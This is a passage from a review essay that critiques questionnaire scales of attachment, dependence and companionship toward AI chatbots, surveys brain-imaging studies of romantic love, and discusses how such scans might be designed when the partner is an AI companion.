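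Other researchers could copy the safeguard of requiring sample chats. Banks excluded people who did not supply them and people whose companion was not a text-based AI. The check was deliberately lenient, since the samples only had to show or clearly imply an exchange, be consistent with each other and match the named platform. Passing it shows that someone talks to a chatbot, but not that they have a companion. Researchers could use the same transcripts to answer harder questions, such as whether the chatbot speaks as a lasting character and whether the user turns to it when upset.

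Banks defines machine companionship as a coordinated connection that unfolds over time, feels positive and is "autotelic", meaning that people value it for its own sake. The questionnaire items came from a review of earlier research and discussions in public forums. A sample of 467 people in Britain and the United States answered 44 of these items, and their answers yielded a 12-item scale with two factors.

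Banks calls the first factor eudaimonic exchange. "Eudaimonic" comes from Aristotle's word for flourishing. The seven items describe the connection as fulfilling, inspiring, meaningful, satisfying, collaborative, a purposeful exchange, and something that "makes me better". The second factor, connective coordination, has five items about being in each other's presence, focusing on one another, experiencing things together, mutual care and a strong bond.

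The two factors correlated at .70 in the first sample and .77 in a second sample of 249, so they share about half to three fifths of their variance. A two-factor model still fitted better than a one-factor model, but its error index of .098 is at the edge of what researchers usually accept.

#### The result that went the wrong way

Banks reasoned that people who value a connection for its own sake should be less motivated by how effective or efficient the AI is. Eudaimonic exchange should therefore have predicted weaker utilitarian motives, but it predicted stronger ones, with a standardised coefficient of .78. The coefficient for connective coordination was −.16, which looks more like companionship for its own sake.

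Those coefficients come from a regression containing both factors, so each describes people who have the same score on the other factor. The plain correlation between one factor and utilitarian motives can be recovered as

correlation = own coefficient + (other factor's coefficient × correlation between the factors).

The correlation with utilitarian motives works out to .78 + (−.16 × .70), or about .67, for eudaimonic exchange, and −.16 + (.78 × .70), or about .39, for connective coordination. So people who scored higher on connective coordination also tended to have stronger utilitarian motives. Its coefficient is negative only after removing what it has in common with eudaimonic exchange.

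Banks reported the failed prediction and ran a follow-up analysis, which suggested two patterns of companionship. In one, social connection and practical benefit go together. In the other, people value being with the AI and reject practical motives. Banks concluded that the definition may need to allow for self-interested companionship. Cronbach and Meehl would accept this as a legitimate response to a failed prediction.

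A simpler explanation is that the factor may have tracked usefulness because several of its items describe a useful tool. An accountant could truthfully call her connection with a tax chatbot collaborative, satisfying and a purposeful exchange. Only one of the 12 items kept, "is meaningful in my life", was written to capture valuing the connection for its own sake, and none was written to capture the connection unfolding over time.

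The scores for different roles support this reading. People who called their AI an assistant, collaborator or employee averaged 4.96 out of 7 on eudaimonic exchange, while those who called it a friend, partner, spouse or sibling averaged 5.62. On connective coordination, the averages were 3.18 and 4.90, a gap about twice as large relative to the spread of scores. A researcher using only part of the scale to study closeness would do better with connective coordination.

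Banks also expected scores to rise with the age of the relationship, but they did not. However, the oldest companion in the data was listed as 533 months old, which must be an error because it would put the companion's creation in about 1981. Judging from the reported mean and standard deviation, that one entry accounts for nearly 60% of the variance in companion age, which makes the lack of correlation almost uninformative.

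Banks does not present the scale as a measure of attachment, and it would make a poor one. None of the items is about seeking comfort or fearing loss. The definition also requires the connection to feel positive, but an attachment can make someone miserable. A woman who fears every evening that her companion will be gone by morning might disagree that the connection is satisfying, even though she is attached to it.

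### One name for several things, several names for one

The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same construct because they have the same name. The jangle fallacy, which the American psychologist Truman Kelley named in 1927, is assuming that two measures capture different constructs because their names differ. Both are easy to commit in research on AI because so many scales appeared within about two years.

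Two questionnaires are called the AI Attachment Scale, and readers could mistakenly assume from the shared name that the two measure the same thing. The label "anxiety" can mislead in the same way. In Chen and colleagues' data, anxiety towards AI on EHARS correlated .39 with HAABI's separation anxiety but .53 with its romantic intimacy. This is unsurprising because the EHARS anxiety items are about wanting affection.

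The term "dependence" covers an even wider range. *Generative artificial intelligence dependency* (Goh, 2025) presents a scale with three factors: preoccupation with AI, negative consequences and withdrawal. The original six studies had 1,223 participants, and a later article by Goh and colleagues reports 1,333. Zhang, Leng and Xu have a scale with nearly the same name, but five of its items are about trusting AI's output and copying it, for example to save time. A student who pastes in an AI-written essay and then doesn't think about AI for a month would score quite differently on the two scales.

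In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026) tested a Spanish version of another questionnaire, in which dependence means excessive trust, compulsive use and difficulty managing without a chatbot. Among 200 students in Paraguay, scores were weakly linked with anxiety symptoms and had no significant link with depression. The link with anxiety disappeared after adjustment for background factors. Because the questionnaire doesn't measure emotional reliance on a companion, these results provide little evidence about whether such reliance is harmful.

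In *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) present a five-item scale of emotional reliance, which they describe as distinct from task use and time spent. *Emotional dependence on AI chatbots* reports the results for 5,855 Chinese adolescents. The items formed one factor and worked the same way across sexes and stages of schooling. Scores correlated .67 with a general measure of chatbot dependence, so the two measures share 45% of their variance, and correcting for unreliability would raise that figure. The scale is therefore only partly distinct from general dependence.

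The more serious problem is that the word "dependence" doesn't fit everything the five items are meant to capture, which is relying on chatbots for comfort, emotional relief and a sense of being understood. Attachment researchers would call much of this a safe haven, and Cheng and Yu call something similar "emotional support". A teenager who talks to a chatbot after a bad day at school, but would happily talk to her sister instead, uses it for comfort without depending on it.

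*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of transcripts from AI companions, also uses the label "emotional dependence". The category covers seeking comfort or support from the AI, and it was among the most common in the study. Expressions of attachment distress appeared in only two transcripts (2.8%), which together contained 27 instances. The other users may still have been attached, since people have little reason to express separation distress while the companion is answering them. A study that counted comfort-seeking as attachment would find far more of it than one that counted distress.

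*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of dependence on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind most current chatbots. The researchers wrote 26 items based on their earlier theory and kept 12 after testing them on 526 people in Britain. Instrumental dependency covers relying on the model for decisions, with items such as "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy". Relationship dependency covers sharing private details, treating the model as a genuine companion and feeling less alone.

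This separation is useful because it puts the accountant and Ines on different subscales, but it is narrow. One standard test requires a factor to explain more of the variance in its own items than it shares with the other factor. The instrumental factor passed by 50.4% to 50.3%. Other tests supported the separation more clearly, and a single-factor model fitted much worse.

Only the instrumental items mention difficulty doing without the model. The relationship items describe closeness and company, so "relationship dependency" may simply be companionship. Yankouskaya and colleagues also replaced "ChatGPT" with "LLM" in their draft and had people answer about the model they used most. That suits instrumental dependence, where one product can replace another, better than it suits a bond with a particular character.

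The word "engagement" also causes confusion, because two scales use it differently. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Development and psychometric evaluation of the AI emotional engagement scale*, define emotional engagement as involvement that goes beyond treating AI as a tool. They interviewed 24 users and tested their final 28 items on 924 people. The items follow a theory of product design with three levels: immediate sensory reactions, experience of use, and later reflection. One item they wrote is about finding the look of the interface comforting, which people could also say of an app that isn't conversational, such as a weather app. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Generative AI Engagement Scale*, use "engagement" to mean how often and how well people use generative AI.

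Xu and colleagues try to distinguish engagement from related constructs. They treat dependence as a possible result or extreme form of engagement. They exclude attachment because, they say, it requires a real, two-way bond, but Ainsworth's theory has no such requirement. Their own definition of engagement also includes "behavioral attachment", which leaves the boundary between engagement and attachment unclear.

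| Scale | Meant to measure | Target | People | Factors | Evidence beyond reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Attachment Scale (Kasturiratna and Hartanto) | Attachment-like bonds | AI systems | 1,259 | Closeness, social substitution, normative regard | Higher with social and emotional use |
| AI Attachment Scale (Cheng and Yu) | Emotional connection beyond usefulness | AI chatbots | 531, then 375 | Support, separation distress, secure base | Predicts behavioural intentions |
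| HAABI (Chen and colleagues) | Emotional bond | "The AI" | 673 | Realism, separation anxiety, investment, romance | Higher when the AI is a friend or partner |
| Machine companionship (Banks) | Positive connection valued for itself | Named companion | 467, then 249 | Eudaimonic exchange, connective coordination | Mixed; one factor tracks usefulness |
| LLM-D12 (Yankouskaya and colleagues) | Reliance for decisions and company | Most-used LLM | 526 | Instrumental, relationship | Linked to trust and internet addiction |
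| Generative AI Dependency (Goh) | Dependency | Generative AI | 1,333 | Preoccupation, consequences, withdrawal | Agrees with an AI addiction scale |
| Emotional dependence (Wei and colleagues) | Reliance for comfort | AI chatbots | 5,855 | One | .67 with general dependence |
| Emotional engagement (Xu and colleagues) | Involvement beyond tool use | AI products | 924 | Sensory, use, reflection | Expected three-part structure |

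Withdrawal and separation distress are the hardest pair to tell apart. Both mean feeling bad when an AI is unavailable, so "I would be upset if I couldn't use it" could measure either. The difference is whether another AI could replace the missing one, as with dependence and attachment in general. An equally good rival product would end a programmer's withdrawal, but Ines would still want Rowan. None of the scales in the table is known to have been checked this way.

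### Disagreements about attachment style and loneliness

Results from the new scales seem to conflict on whether a person's attachment style in human relationships predicts a bond with AI. Yang and Oshio found a correlation of only .17 between anxiety towards people and anxiety towards AI, and none for avoidance. Chen and colleagues report .54 for anxiety and −.38 for avoidance, and Cheng and Yu report coefficients of .44 for anxiety and −.53 for avoidance.

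These figures describe more than one predictor. Chen and colleagues used EHARS, which measures anxiety and avoidance towards AI. Their result means that people who want affection from an AI also report a stronger bond with it, so the study nearly measured the same thing twice. Cheng and Yu found that anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in AI, was the best predictor of "AI attachment orientations". That phrase suggests that they may also have measured anxiety and avoidance towards AI, and the size of their coefficients fits that reading.

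Kasturiratna and Hartanto found that people with higher anxious attachment were more likely to turn to AI when human contact was lacking, which is compatible with Yang and Oshio's weak positive correlation. Most of the disagreement disappears if we exclude the results for attachment towards AI, and the best current guess is that anxiously attached people are somewhat more drawn to AI.

The findings on loneliness are harder to reconcile. Kasturiratna and Hartanto found that lonelier people scored higher on attachment to AI, and Goh found that they scored higher on dependency. In Banks's first sample, people who scored higher on eudaimonic exchange were slightly less lonely, while connective coordination was not linked to loneliness. In the second sample, neither factor was linked to loneliness.

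The failure to replicate is weak evidence that there is no link. The first result was small (a coefficient of −.17), and if the true effect were that size, a second sample of 249 would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. A small negative effect also would not contradict the other two studies, because the scales measure different things. Social substitution means relying on AI for needs that other people might meet, and lonely people have more of these needs. Banks's items describe a rewarding connection, which sociable people can have too.

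Comparing LLM-D12 with a loneliness scale would raise a similar problem. Two of its six relationship items are about the model helping the user "feel less alone", and they have the highest loadings on that factor, both above .9. Someone who is never lonely has no loneliness for a chatbot to relieve, so part of any correlation would come from the wording of the items.

The choice of participants could also matter, because Banks recruited only people who already used AI for social purposes. Loneliness might lead people to start talking to a chatbot without affecting how good the connection becomes. It would then predict attachment in a sample that included people who use AI only for work, but not in Banks's sample. If companionship also relieves loneliness, a one-time survey could find no link, because the lonely people who sought out a companion would by then be less lonely. Researchers would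 have to measure loneliness before people start using a companion, and again some months later, to tell these explanations apart.

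## How brain imaging has studied bonds between people

A person in a brain scanner can look at a photograph of someone they love without describing the relationship, so the result does not depend on how they interpret words such as "close". Researchers have studied romantic partners this way since 2000. They still have to choose what to compare the partner's photograph with and decide what any difference in brain activity means.

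### What each technique can reach

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When brain cells in one area become more active, more blood flows there over the next few seconds and brings more oxygen than the cells use. The extra oxygen changes the magnetic properties of the blood. The scanner detects that change, and researchers infer the cells' activity from it.

Much of the research on love concerns the brain's reward system, a set of regions that respond to things people want or enjoy. One of these regions is the ventral tegmental area, a cluster of cells in the midbrain less than a centimetre across. It supplies the chemical messenger dopamine to other regions, including the nucleus accumbens and the caudate nucleus. All three lie too deep in the brain for some cheaper techniques to measure.

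| Technique | What it records | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen, over seconds | The whole brain, but the smallest deep regions only coarsely |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy | Blood oxygen, from light shone through the scalp | The outer cortex only |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity, in milliseconds | Mainly the cortex; deep sources are hard to locate |
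| Positron emission tomography (PET) | A radioactive tracer, over many minutes | Deep and outer regions |

Near-infrared spectroscopy lets people sit up and move about, but it cannot measure activity in the deep reward regions. fMRI can, although it does not identify which neurotransmitter is involved. PET comes closer to measuring dopamine, using a tracer that binds to the same receptors. *Imaging the passionate stage of romantic love by dopamine dynamics* describes ten people who viewed pictures of their partners and of friends. Dopamine activity differed significantly between the two in two regions of the frontal cortex. Most claims about dopamine and love rest on fMRI responses in dopamine-rich regions, which are less direct evidence.

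### The photograph method

Aron, Fisher and colleagues (2005), in *Reward, Motivation, and Emotion Systems Associated With Early-Stage Intense Romantic Love*, followed what has become the standard procedure:

1. They recruited ten women and seven men, aged 18 to 26, who said they were intensely in love. On average they had been in love for seven months.
2. Each participant supplied a photograph of the partner and one of an acquaintance of the same age and sex who aroused no strong feelings. The researchers cropped both to show only the head.
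3. In the scanner, participants looked at the partner for 30 seconds and then counted backwards in sevens from a number such as 8,421, to clear their feelings. They looked at the acquaintance for 30 seconds and counted again. The cycle ran six times.
4. For each part of the brain, the researchers subtracted the response to the acquaintance from the response to the partner.
5. They interpreted what was left as the response to a loved person.

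The team chose photographs because, in pilot work, photographs had brought out feelings of love better than a touch or a voice. The team also told participants to think about a pleasant, non-sexual event with their partner, and about something ordinary, such as watching television, with the acquaintance, so the photographs served partly as prompts for memories. One person recalled walking back from a shop with their partner at three in the morning and kissing on the way.

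The right ventral tegmental area and parts of the caudate responded more to the partner. Aron and colleagues concluded that early romantic love is better described as a drive to be with a particular person than as a single emotion, because it can lead to euphoria or anxiety.

### Similar regions, different conclusions

Andreas Bartels and Semir Zeki published the first study of this kind in 2000. Their 17 participants had been in love for 29 months on average, much longer than Aron's participants. The study compared responses to the partner with responses to three friends of the same sex as the partner and of similar age, whom the participant had known for about as long. The caudate responded more to the partner, as did the neighbouring putamen and parts of the insula and the anterior cingulate, two areas of cortex involved in emotion. The amygdala, which helps process threats and faces,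 responded less.

Aron and colleagues found many of their results "remarkably similar" to those of Bartels and Zeki, but the two teams drew different conclusions. Bartels and Zeki thought they had found a network unique to romantic love, because this combination of regions had not appeared in earlier studies of emotion. Aron and colleagues thought love draws on general systems rather than a specialised one.

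Zeki and Romaya (2010), in *The Brain Reaction to Viewing Faces of Opposite- and Same-Sex Romantic Partners*, scanned 28 people and kept the data from 24: six heterosexual and six homosexual people of each sex. Their relationships had lasted from four months to 23 years. The caudate again responded more to the partner than to friends, as did the hippocampus, the hypothalamus and other regions. They found no significant differences by sex or sexual orientation, but with six people in each group they could easily have missed a moderate one.

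Of the four people excluded from the study, one had a faulty scan, another fell asleep, a third later reported deep problems in their relationship, and the fourth said she had thought about her lover throughout, even while looking at the neutral faces. All four showed little or no extra response to their partner. The fourth may have been as much in love as any other participant, but subtracting her response to the neutral faces from her response to her lover's face removed the evidence.

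### What the subtraction assumes

If the response to a photograph is a simple sum of separate parts, the result of the subtraction is

partner − acquaintance = difference in bond + difference in appearance + difference in familiarity + difference in memories.

Researchers want only the first term, so they try to keep the other three close to zero.

The method relies on one recognisable face to represent the person. Zeki and Romaya converted their photographs to grey and removed earrings and scarves, and participants still recognised their partners, because a human partner has a single face that changes slowly. An AI persona, however, may have no face. Faces also have effects unrelated to a bond. Aron and colleagues had outsiders rate the photographs for attractiveness. The more attractive they rated the partner relative to the acquaintance, the stronger the participant's response in the left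 ventral tegmental area, with a correlation of .74.

Aron and colleagues argued that attractiveness did not explain their main result, because that response was on the right side of the brain. But the two sides are hard to tell apart in their images, because the peak was 2 millimetres from the midline and they had smoothed the images over 8 millimetres. Later researchers controlled for attractiveness more simply, by choosing acquaintances who were as attractive as the partners.

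Familiarity is harder to match. Bartels and Zeki chose friends whom the participants had known for as long as their partners, but people may see their partners much more often than their friends.

Memories are the hardest to match, because a shared history is part of what makes a person irreplaceable. Aron's study compared a happy memory with a dull one, and a researcher could improve on that by asking for happy memories of both people. But if the participant's history with the control person was equally long, close and happy, that person might well be another attachment figure, such as a sister. Subtracting the response to her could remove the attachment response the researcher wanted to study.

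### Comfort during pain

*Viewing Pictures of a Romantic Partner Reduces Experimental Pain* (Younger, Aron and colleagues, 2010) came closer to testing whether a partner is a safe haven, meaning a source of comfort, because participants were in pain when they saw their partner's picture. Looking at the picture on an ordinary day does not test this. The researchers applied painful heat to the hands of 15 students in the first nine months of a relationship. Meanwhile, the students looked at pictures of their partner or of an equally attractive acquaintance they had known for about as long, or did a word task, such as thinking of sports that do not use a ball.

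At the moderate temperature, students rated their pain at 3.7 out of 10 while looking at the acquaintance's picture and 2.4 while looking at the partner's. At the high temperature, the ratings were 7.2 and 6.2. The word task also lowered the ratings to 2.4 and 6.2, so it relieved pain as much as the partner's picture did.

Students who got more pain relief from the partner's picture had more activity in the caudate, the nucleus accumbens and other reward regions, but relief from the word task did not follow that pattern. This suggests that the picture did more than distract them. However, six of the 15 students guessed that the study was about pain, and they may have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. The study also shows only that a partner's picture can comfort someone, since the students had no choice of whom to turn to.

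An earlier experiment complicates the interpretation. *An attachment theoretical perspective for the neural representation of close others* (Laurita, Hazan and Spreng, 2019) describes a 2006 study by James Coan and colleagues in which married people held a spouse's or a stranger's hand while expecting something painful. Holding a spouse's hand was associated with less activity in the left caudate and nucleus accumbens, whereas in Younger's study greater comfort was associated with more activity in those regions. The tasks and couples differed, but a researcher who used nucleus accumbens activity to measure comfort would draw opposite conclusions from the two experiments.

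### Stories in place of photographs

Rinne, Lahnakoski and colleagues (2024), in *Six types of loves differentially recruit reward and social cognition brain areas*, used short spoken stories to evoke feelings of love in 55 Finnish parents, all in a relationship. Each story lasted about 14 seconds and was about a partner, a child, a friend, a stranger, a pet or nature. In one, the listener is in the laundry room with their partner, who is loading the washer, and suddenly remembers what a lovely person the partner is. Every story ended by telling the listener that they felt love, and was followed by ten seconds of silence for them to dwell on the feeling. Neutral stories described things like the view from a bus.

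Brain activity varied with the object of love. Stories about love for partners, children and friends produced more widespread activity in the reward system than stories about love for strangers or pets. Love for people also activated regions involved in thinking about other minds more than love for pets or nature did. Stories about love for nature activated some visual and parietal areas that the stories about love for people did not.

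When they heard the pet stories, the 27 participants who owned pets had more activity than the others in several brain regions, including some involved in thinking about other minds. Everyone heard the same words, so the difference must come from the listeners. The owners probably thought of an animal they knew, but people who respond warmly to animals are also more likely to get a pet.

Stories let researchers study bonds that photographs cannot represent, but give them less control. Listeners who hear "your partner" must choose whom to imagine, and nobody can check whom they chose. The neutral stories contained no social interaction, so subtracting the response to them leaves activity related to being with other people as well as to love. The stories about strangers all involved helping someone, and Rinne and colleagues acknowledge that the response to them might be compassion. Participants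 had also spent a few minutes the evening before thinking about what each kind of love felt like. The scans therefore recorded love that people imagined on request, which may differ from what they feel when their partner is present.

### A difference that fades

In *Reduced neural specificity for a romantic partner in the nucleus accumbens* (Fujisaki, Ueda and colleagues, 2025), 47 heterosexual men first saw a face that indicated whether the next clip would feature their girlfriend, a close female friend or a close male friend. They then had to press a button as soon as a white square appeared. If they were fast enough, the person in the clip smiled and perhaps waved or clapped. The researchers analysed brain activity during the short wait before the square appeared, when the men were anticipating the clip.

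Average activity in the nucleus accumbens did not differ significantly between the girlfriend and the female friend. The researchers then trained a program to tell which of the two women a man was waiting for from the pattern of activity across the region. The program scored .57 on a scale where guessing would score .50 and perfect accuracy 1, a small but statistically significant improvement over guessing. The same method could not reliably tell the girlfriend from the male friend.

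The girlfriend and the female friend were harder to tell apart from brain activity in men in longer relationships (a correlation of −.39). Adjusting for the men's reported intimacy, passion and commitment barely changed this correlation. Fujisaki warned against concluding that love or relationship quality declines, in an interview with Dolan (2026) for *The surprising way the brain's dopamine-rich reward center adapts*.

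The work of Cindy Hazan and colleagues suggests that a full attachment takes about two years to form. If so, a brain measure of attachment should grow stronger over that time. This one was weaker in longer relationships, which is a reason not to treat it as a measure of attachment. However, the study compared different men at one point in time rather than following the same men. The program may also have been detecting frequent contact, since the men had been in touch with their girlfriends on 28 of the previous 30 days and with the female friends on about four.

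Other evidence, however, shows that a strong brain response to a spouse can last for decades. *Neural correlates of long-term intense romantic love* (2011) reports on 17 people who had been married for an average of 21 years. Their ventral tegmental area and dorsal striatum, which includes the caudate, still responded more to the spouse than to a close friend or an acquaintance. According to *Neuroimaging of human and non-human animal emotion and affect*, a review that discusses the study, the response in the nucleus accumbens was larger in people who had been married longer. Because all the participants reported intense love for their spouses, the study does not show that a strong response usually lasts.

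Scanning the same people twice is a better way to study change. In *Temporal Changes in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Activation of Heterosexual Couples*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2009) scanned five couples twice, 180 days apart, and found that the caudate responded less to the lover the second time. But the caudate had not been among the regions that responded more to lovers than to friends in the first scan. The researchers also used a lenient statistical threshold and did not correct for testing thousands of points in the brain. They report in the abstract that scores for passionate love fell significantly, but in the results section that the fall was not significant.

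### Inferring a feeling from a brain region

These interpretations rely on what neuroscientists call reverse inference, which means inferring a state of mind from activity in a brain region. Even if attachment always activated the caudate, activity there would not establish attachment, because other things activate the caudate too.

Aron and colleagues chose which brain regions to examine partly from earlier studies in which people had received cocaine, money or chocolate. *Intense, Passionate, Romantic Love*, a review of love and addiction, notes that the same reward regions are implicated in drug abuse. In Aron's study, the part of the caudate that responded most strongly in the most passionate participants was also more active while people counted backwards in sevens than while they looked at the acquaintance. Activity there does not by itself show that a person loves whatever they are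 attending to.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a response can reveal. Suppose a region responds in 80% of people looking at someone they are attached to, and in 40% of people looking at someone they merely find exciting. A researcher scans people who have been dating for three months, of whom perhaps one in ten is attached. The probability that a person whose region responds is attached is

(.80 × .10) / (.80 × .10 + .40 × .90) = .18.

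About four in five of the people who show the response are therefore not attached. Among people who have been with their partner for ten years, perhaps nine in ten are attached, and the same calculation gives a 95% probability that someone who shows the response is attached. The scan raises the researcher's confidence only from 90% to 95%.

A response would be more informative if it rarely occurred without attachment. If the region responded in only 4% of unattached people, the probability of attachment for the new couples would rise from .18 to .69. To establish such a low rate, researchers would have to scan people while they look at many other things they like, from food to favourite singers. *Electrophysiological Correlates of Romantic Love*, a review of EEG research, sensibly holds that there are no "love brain regions", and that the effects of love on brain signals are evidence about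 the mental processes that love affects.

### Whether a second scan would agree

Ranking people by the strength of their attachment requires a measure that is stable from one day to the next. In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (2020), Maxwell Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 experiments with 1,008 participants and found an average reliability of about .40, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from stable differences between people. Most psychologists would consider a questionnaire with that reliability unusable for judging individuals.

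A task can have low reliability in this sense and still give a dependable average for a group. If almost everyone's caudate responds about as strongly to a partner, the average will be clear, but the small differences between people will be mostly noise. Subtracting one of a person's responses from another can make this worse, because it cancels much of what is stable in the two responses and keeps the errors in both.

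Low reliability weakens correlations with brain measures, as it does with questionnaires. The passion questionnaire in Aron's study had a Cronbach's alpha of .81. If the brain measure had the average reliability of .40, the expected correlation would be only √(.81 × .40), or .57, even if the underlying relationship were perfect. Aron and colleagues reported a correlation of .60 between passion and activity in the caudate. Their brain measure may have been more reliable than average, but chance probably contributed too. With 17 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .17 to .84, and Zeki and Romaya found no significant correlation with the same questionnaire in 24 people.

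The fall in caudate activity that Kim and colleagues found after six months is equally hard to interpret. To tell how much of it reflects a change in the relationship, we would need to know how much the measure varies from week to week in couples whose feelings have not changed.

### How much of this is attachment

Laurita, Cindy Hazan and colleagues reviewed this research from the standpoint of attachment theory. They call early romances "pre-attachment" relationships. About half of the studies they reviewed did not report how long the relationships had lasted. The most common questionnaire was the Passionate Love Scale, which Aron, Younger and Zeki all used. Laurita and colleagues think its items are closer to symptoms of infatuation than to signs of a lasting bond. All of Aron's and Younger's participants had been in love or together for less than 18 months. If attachment takes two years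 to develop, as Hazan estimates, many of them would not yet have been fully attached to the person in the photograph.

Two studies by Laurita's team looked for attachment more directly. In the first, people who had been with a partner for over two years judged how well various traits described the partner, a parent, a close friend, an acquaintance and themselves. Parts of the cingulate cortex and the insula were more active when they judged the partner or themselves than when they judged the parent or friend. In the second, younger adults judged a parent and older adults judged a child. The more attached people felt to that parent or child, the less active the anterior cingulate and the insula were. Laurita and colleagues suggest that this is because an attachment figure takes less effort to bring to mind. That is plausible, but more activity in these regions then counts as a sign of attachment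 in one study and less activity in the other.

So brain imaging has not produced a measure of attachment, even between humans. The photograph studies are reasonable evidence that people in love respond to a partner, on average, as they do to other things they strongly want. This is relevant to proximity, the first of the four markers. The pain experiments are relevant to the safe haven, but none of the experiments described here tested whether a partner serves as a secure base. Laurita and colleagues recommend recruiting people who report an attachment to a partner or parent, and then scanning them. The scans could show how the brain responds to an attachment figure, but the evidence that the partner or parent is one would still come from a questionnaire.

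## Choosing what to show in a scanner when the partner is an AI

To repeat Aron's experiment with Ines and Rowan, a researcher would first have to decide what to show Ines. A photograph of his face would do for a boyfriend, but Rowan could be represented by his name, a year of messages, a portrait that Ines could replace at any time, or a synthetic voice that changed when she moved him to another app. Łukasik and Gut (2025), in *From robots to chatbots*, point out that chatbots have no visual form, which rules out some of the methods psychologists use to study how people perceive one another.

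The researcher also needs a control, ideally one identical to the stimulus except that Ines has no bond with it. No control can match the stimulus perfectly, but some come much closer than others.

### Pictures and logos

A portrait is the obvious substitute for a photograph. If Ines has looked at the same one for a year, it probably brings Rowan to mind. But unlike a photograph of a husband, the portrait shows a face she designed. She may have adjusted it until she liked it, so a strong response could reflect her taste in men or her pride in the picture.

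A photograph of an acquaintance would not control for this. A better comparison is a second portrait that Ines made with the same tool and likes just as much, but of a character she has never talked to. She would need to see it often for some weeks before the scan, perhaps as her phone background, so that it was as familiar as the first.

Researchers could also show each participant portraits of other participants' companions. Each face would then be familiar to one participant and unfamiliar to the rest, so faces that most people find attractive would not bias the average. This would not control for individual taste, so the second homemade portrait is still useful.

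Even a well-controlled portrait may be better for studying desire than attachment. PsyPost's *Psychology study sheds light on the phenomenon of waifus and husbandos* describes a survey of people attracted to fictional characters, in which a character's looks were associated with sexual attraction and its personality with emotional connection. If the same is true of AI companions, a picture leaves out much of what matters to the bond.

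The app's logo is easier to standardise because every user sees the same one, but this makes it a poor stand-in for Rowan. Someone who uses the app only to practise Spanish sees the logo as often as Ines does. Ines's response could reflect the brand, or her habit of opening the app in free moments.

One control for the AI app's logo is the logo of another app that Ines opens just as often, such as her bank's. Another is a group of people who use the same AI app heavily for work. If an accountant who uses it to look up tax rules responds to its logo as strongly as Ines does, the response is not evidence of attachment. The AI app's logo is probably most useful as a control, to check whether Ines responds more to Rowan than to the product he runs on.

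### Companions with no picture, or with hundreds

Some companions' appearance exists only in words. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Theodore Trovato, a customised version of Claude who is in a relationship with a woman called Vera. He describes himself as having dark hair, a strong jaw and brown eyes that turn amber-gold in some lights. A researcher could generate a picture from those details, but Vera might think it looked nothing like him.

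Requiring a portrait of the AI partner would bias the results by leaving out people whose partners exist only as text. AlphaGalileo's *Romantic relationships with AI evolve in a similar way to human ones* reports on interviews with 17 people whose AI partners ran on general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as on Character.AI and Replika. Someone who has spent a year with a text-only companion may care more about conversation, and less about looks, than someone who chose a face on the first day.

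Other users have too many pictures. Suppose Ines generates a new picture of Rowan for every scene, so that he appears on a beach, in a Victorian drawing room and as a cartoon. If she picks her favourite for the scan, it will probably be unusually attractive and familiar. The researcher could instead take a random sample from her collection and compare it with the same number of pictures of another character she has illustrated.

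A further test would be to add a few pictures of Rowan that Ines has never seen. If she recognises Rowan in them and responds much as she does to the old ones, familiarity with a particular image cannot explain her response. If only the old favourite has an effect, she may be responding mainly to a picture she likes, even if she is attached to Rowan.

### Voices, names and saved messages

A voice can be as recognisable as a face, but a company may offer the same synthetic voice to thousands of customers. Voices also affect the brain in ways unrelated to any bond. *Neural mechanisms of video learning influenced by pedagogical agents' image and voice* used near-infrared spectroscopy to record brain activity in people watching a human or animated teacher with a human or machine voice. The human voice produced more activity than the machine voice in the frontal pole, the middle temporal gyrus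 and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The animated teacher produced more activity than the human teacher in parts of the same three regions and in the inferior frontal gyrus. These differences don't suggest that the viewers were attached to the teacher.

To control for the sound of the voice, a researcher could play Ines the same sentences in Rowan's voice and in another synthetic voice she hears as often, perhaps her satnav's. The researcher should also play her something impersonal in Rowan's voice, such as a weather forecast. A response to the forecast would suggest that she likes the voice, whatever it is saying.

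Nearly every companion has a name, even those without a picture or a voice. But "Rowan" might also remind Ines of a former classmate or a tree. The control names should be about as long and as common as the companion's, and should include the name of a friend she messages regularly and one she chose herself for something unimportant, such as a video game character. Nicknames need a separate comparison because they already express affection. Vera began calling Theodore "Teddy" the same month they declared their love. If a user calls her companion "ChatGPT", the name has the same problem as a logo.

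A single word may also be too weak a stimulus, since even a voice worked less well than a photograph in Aron's pilot work.

Saved messages are closer to what many users describe as their companion, since they show how it talks and record the couple's history. They are also the hardest stimuli to match with a control. A message from Rowan differs from a page of instructions in its length, its emotional tone and how often Ines has read it. Almost anyone might also respond to being told that they are loved. If Ines chooses the messages, she will pick the best ones, so the researcher could, with her consent, draw them at random from the chat history and compare them with equally warm messages that another chatbot wrote to her.

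An even better design would keep the words identical and change only the supposed author. Before Ines reads "I hope tomorrow goes better," the researcher could tell her on one trial that Rowan wrote it and on another that a different chatbot did. Both statements would be true if the researcher had both chatbots write the sentence beforehand. Each sentence would appear equally often under each name, so neither its wording nor the effort of reading it could explain a difference in the average response.

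A researcher could scan Ines while she waits for a message, much as Fujisaki and colleagues scanned men waiting for a clip of their girlfriend. Ines would see who was about to write to her, and the researcher would analyse the seconds before the message appeared. This would measure what she expected from Rowan, separately from her reaction to what he wrote.

### Live conversation

People mostly talk with their companions, so conversation is the most realistic stimulus, but it is also the hardest to control. Ines would be reading, composing replies, waiting and perhaps laughing, and no other participant would have the same conversation. In an fMRI scanner, she would have to do this lying down with her head almost still. Near-infrared spectroscopy would let her sit at a desk, but it can't measure activity in the deep reward regions.

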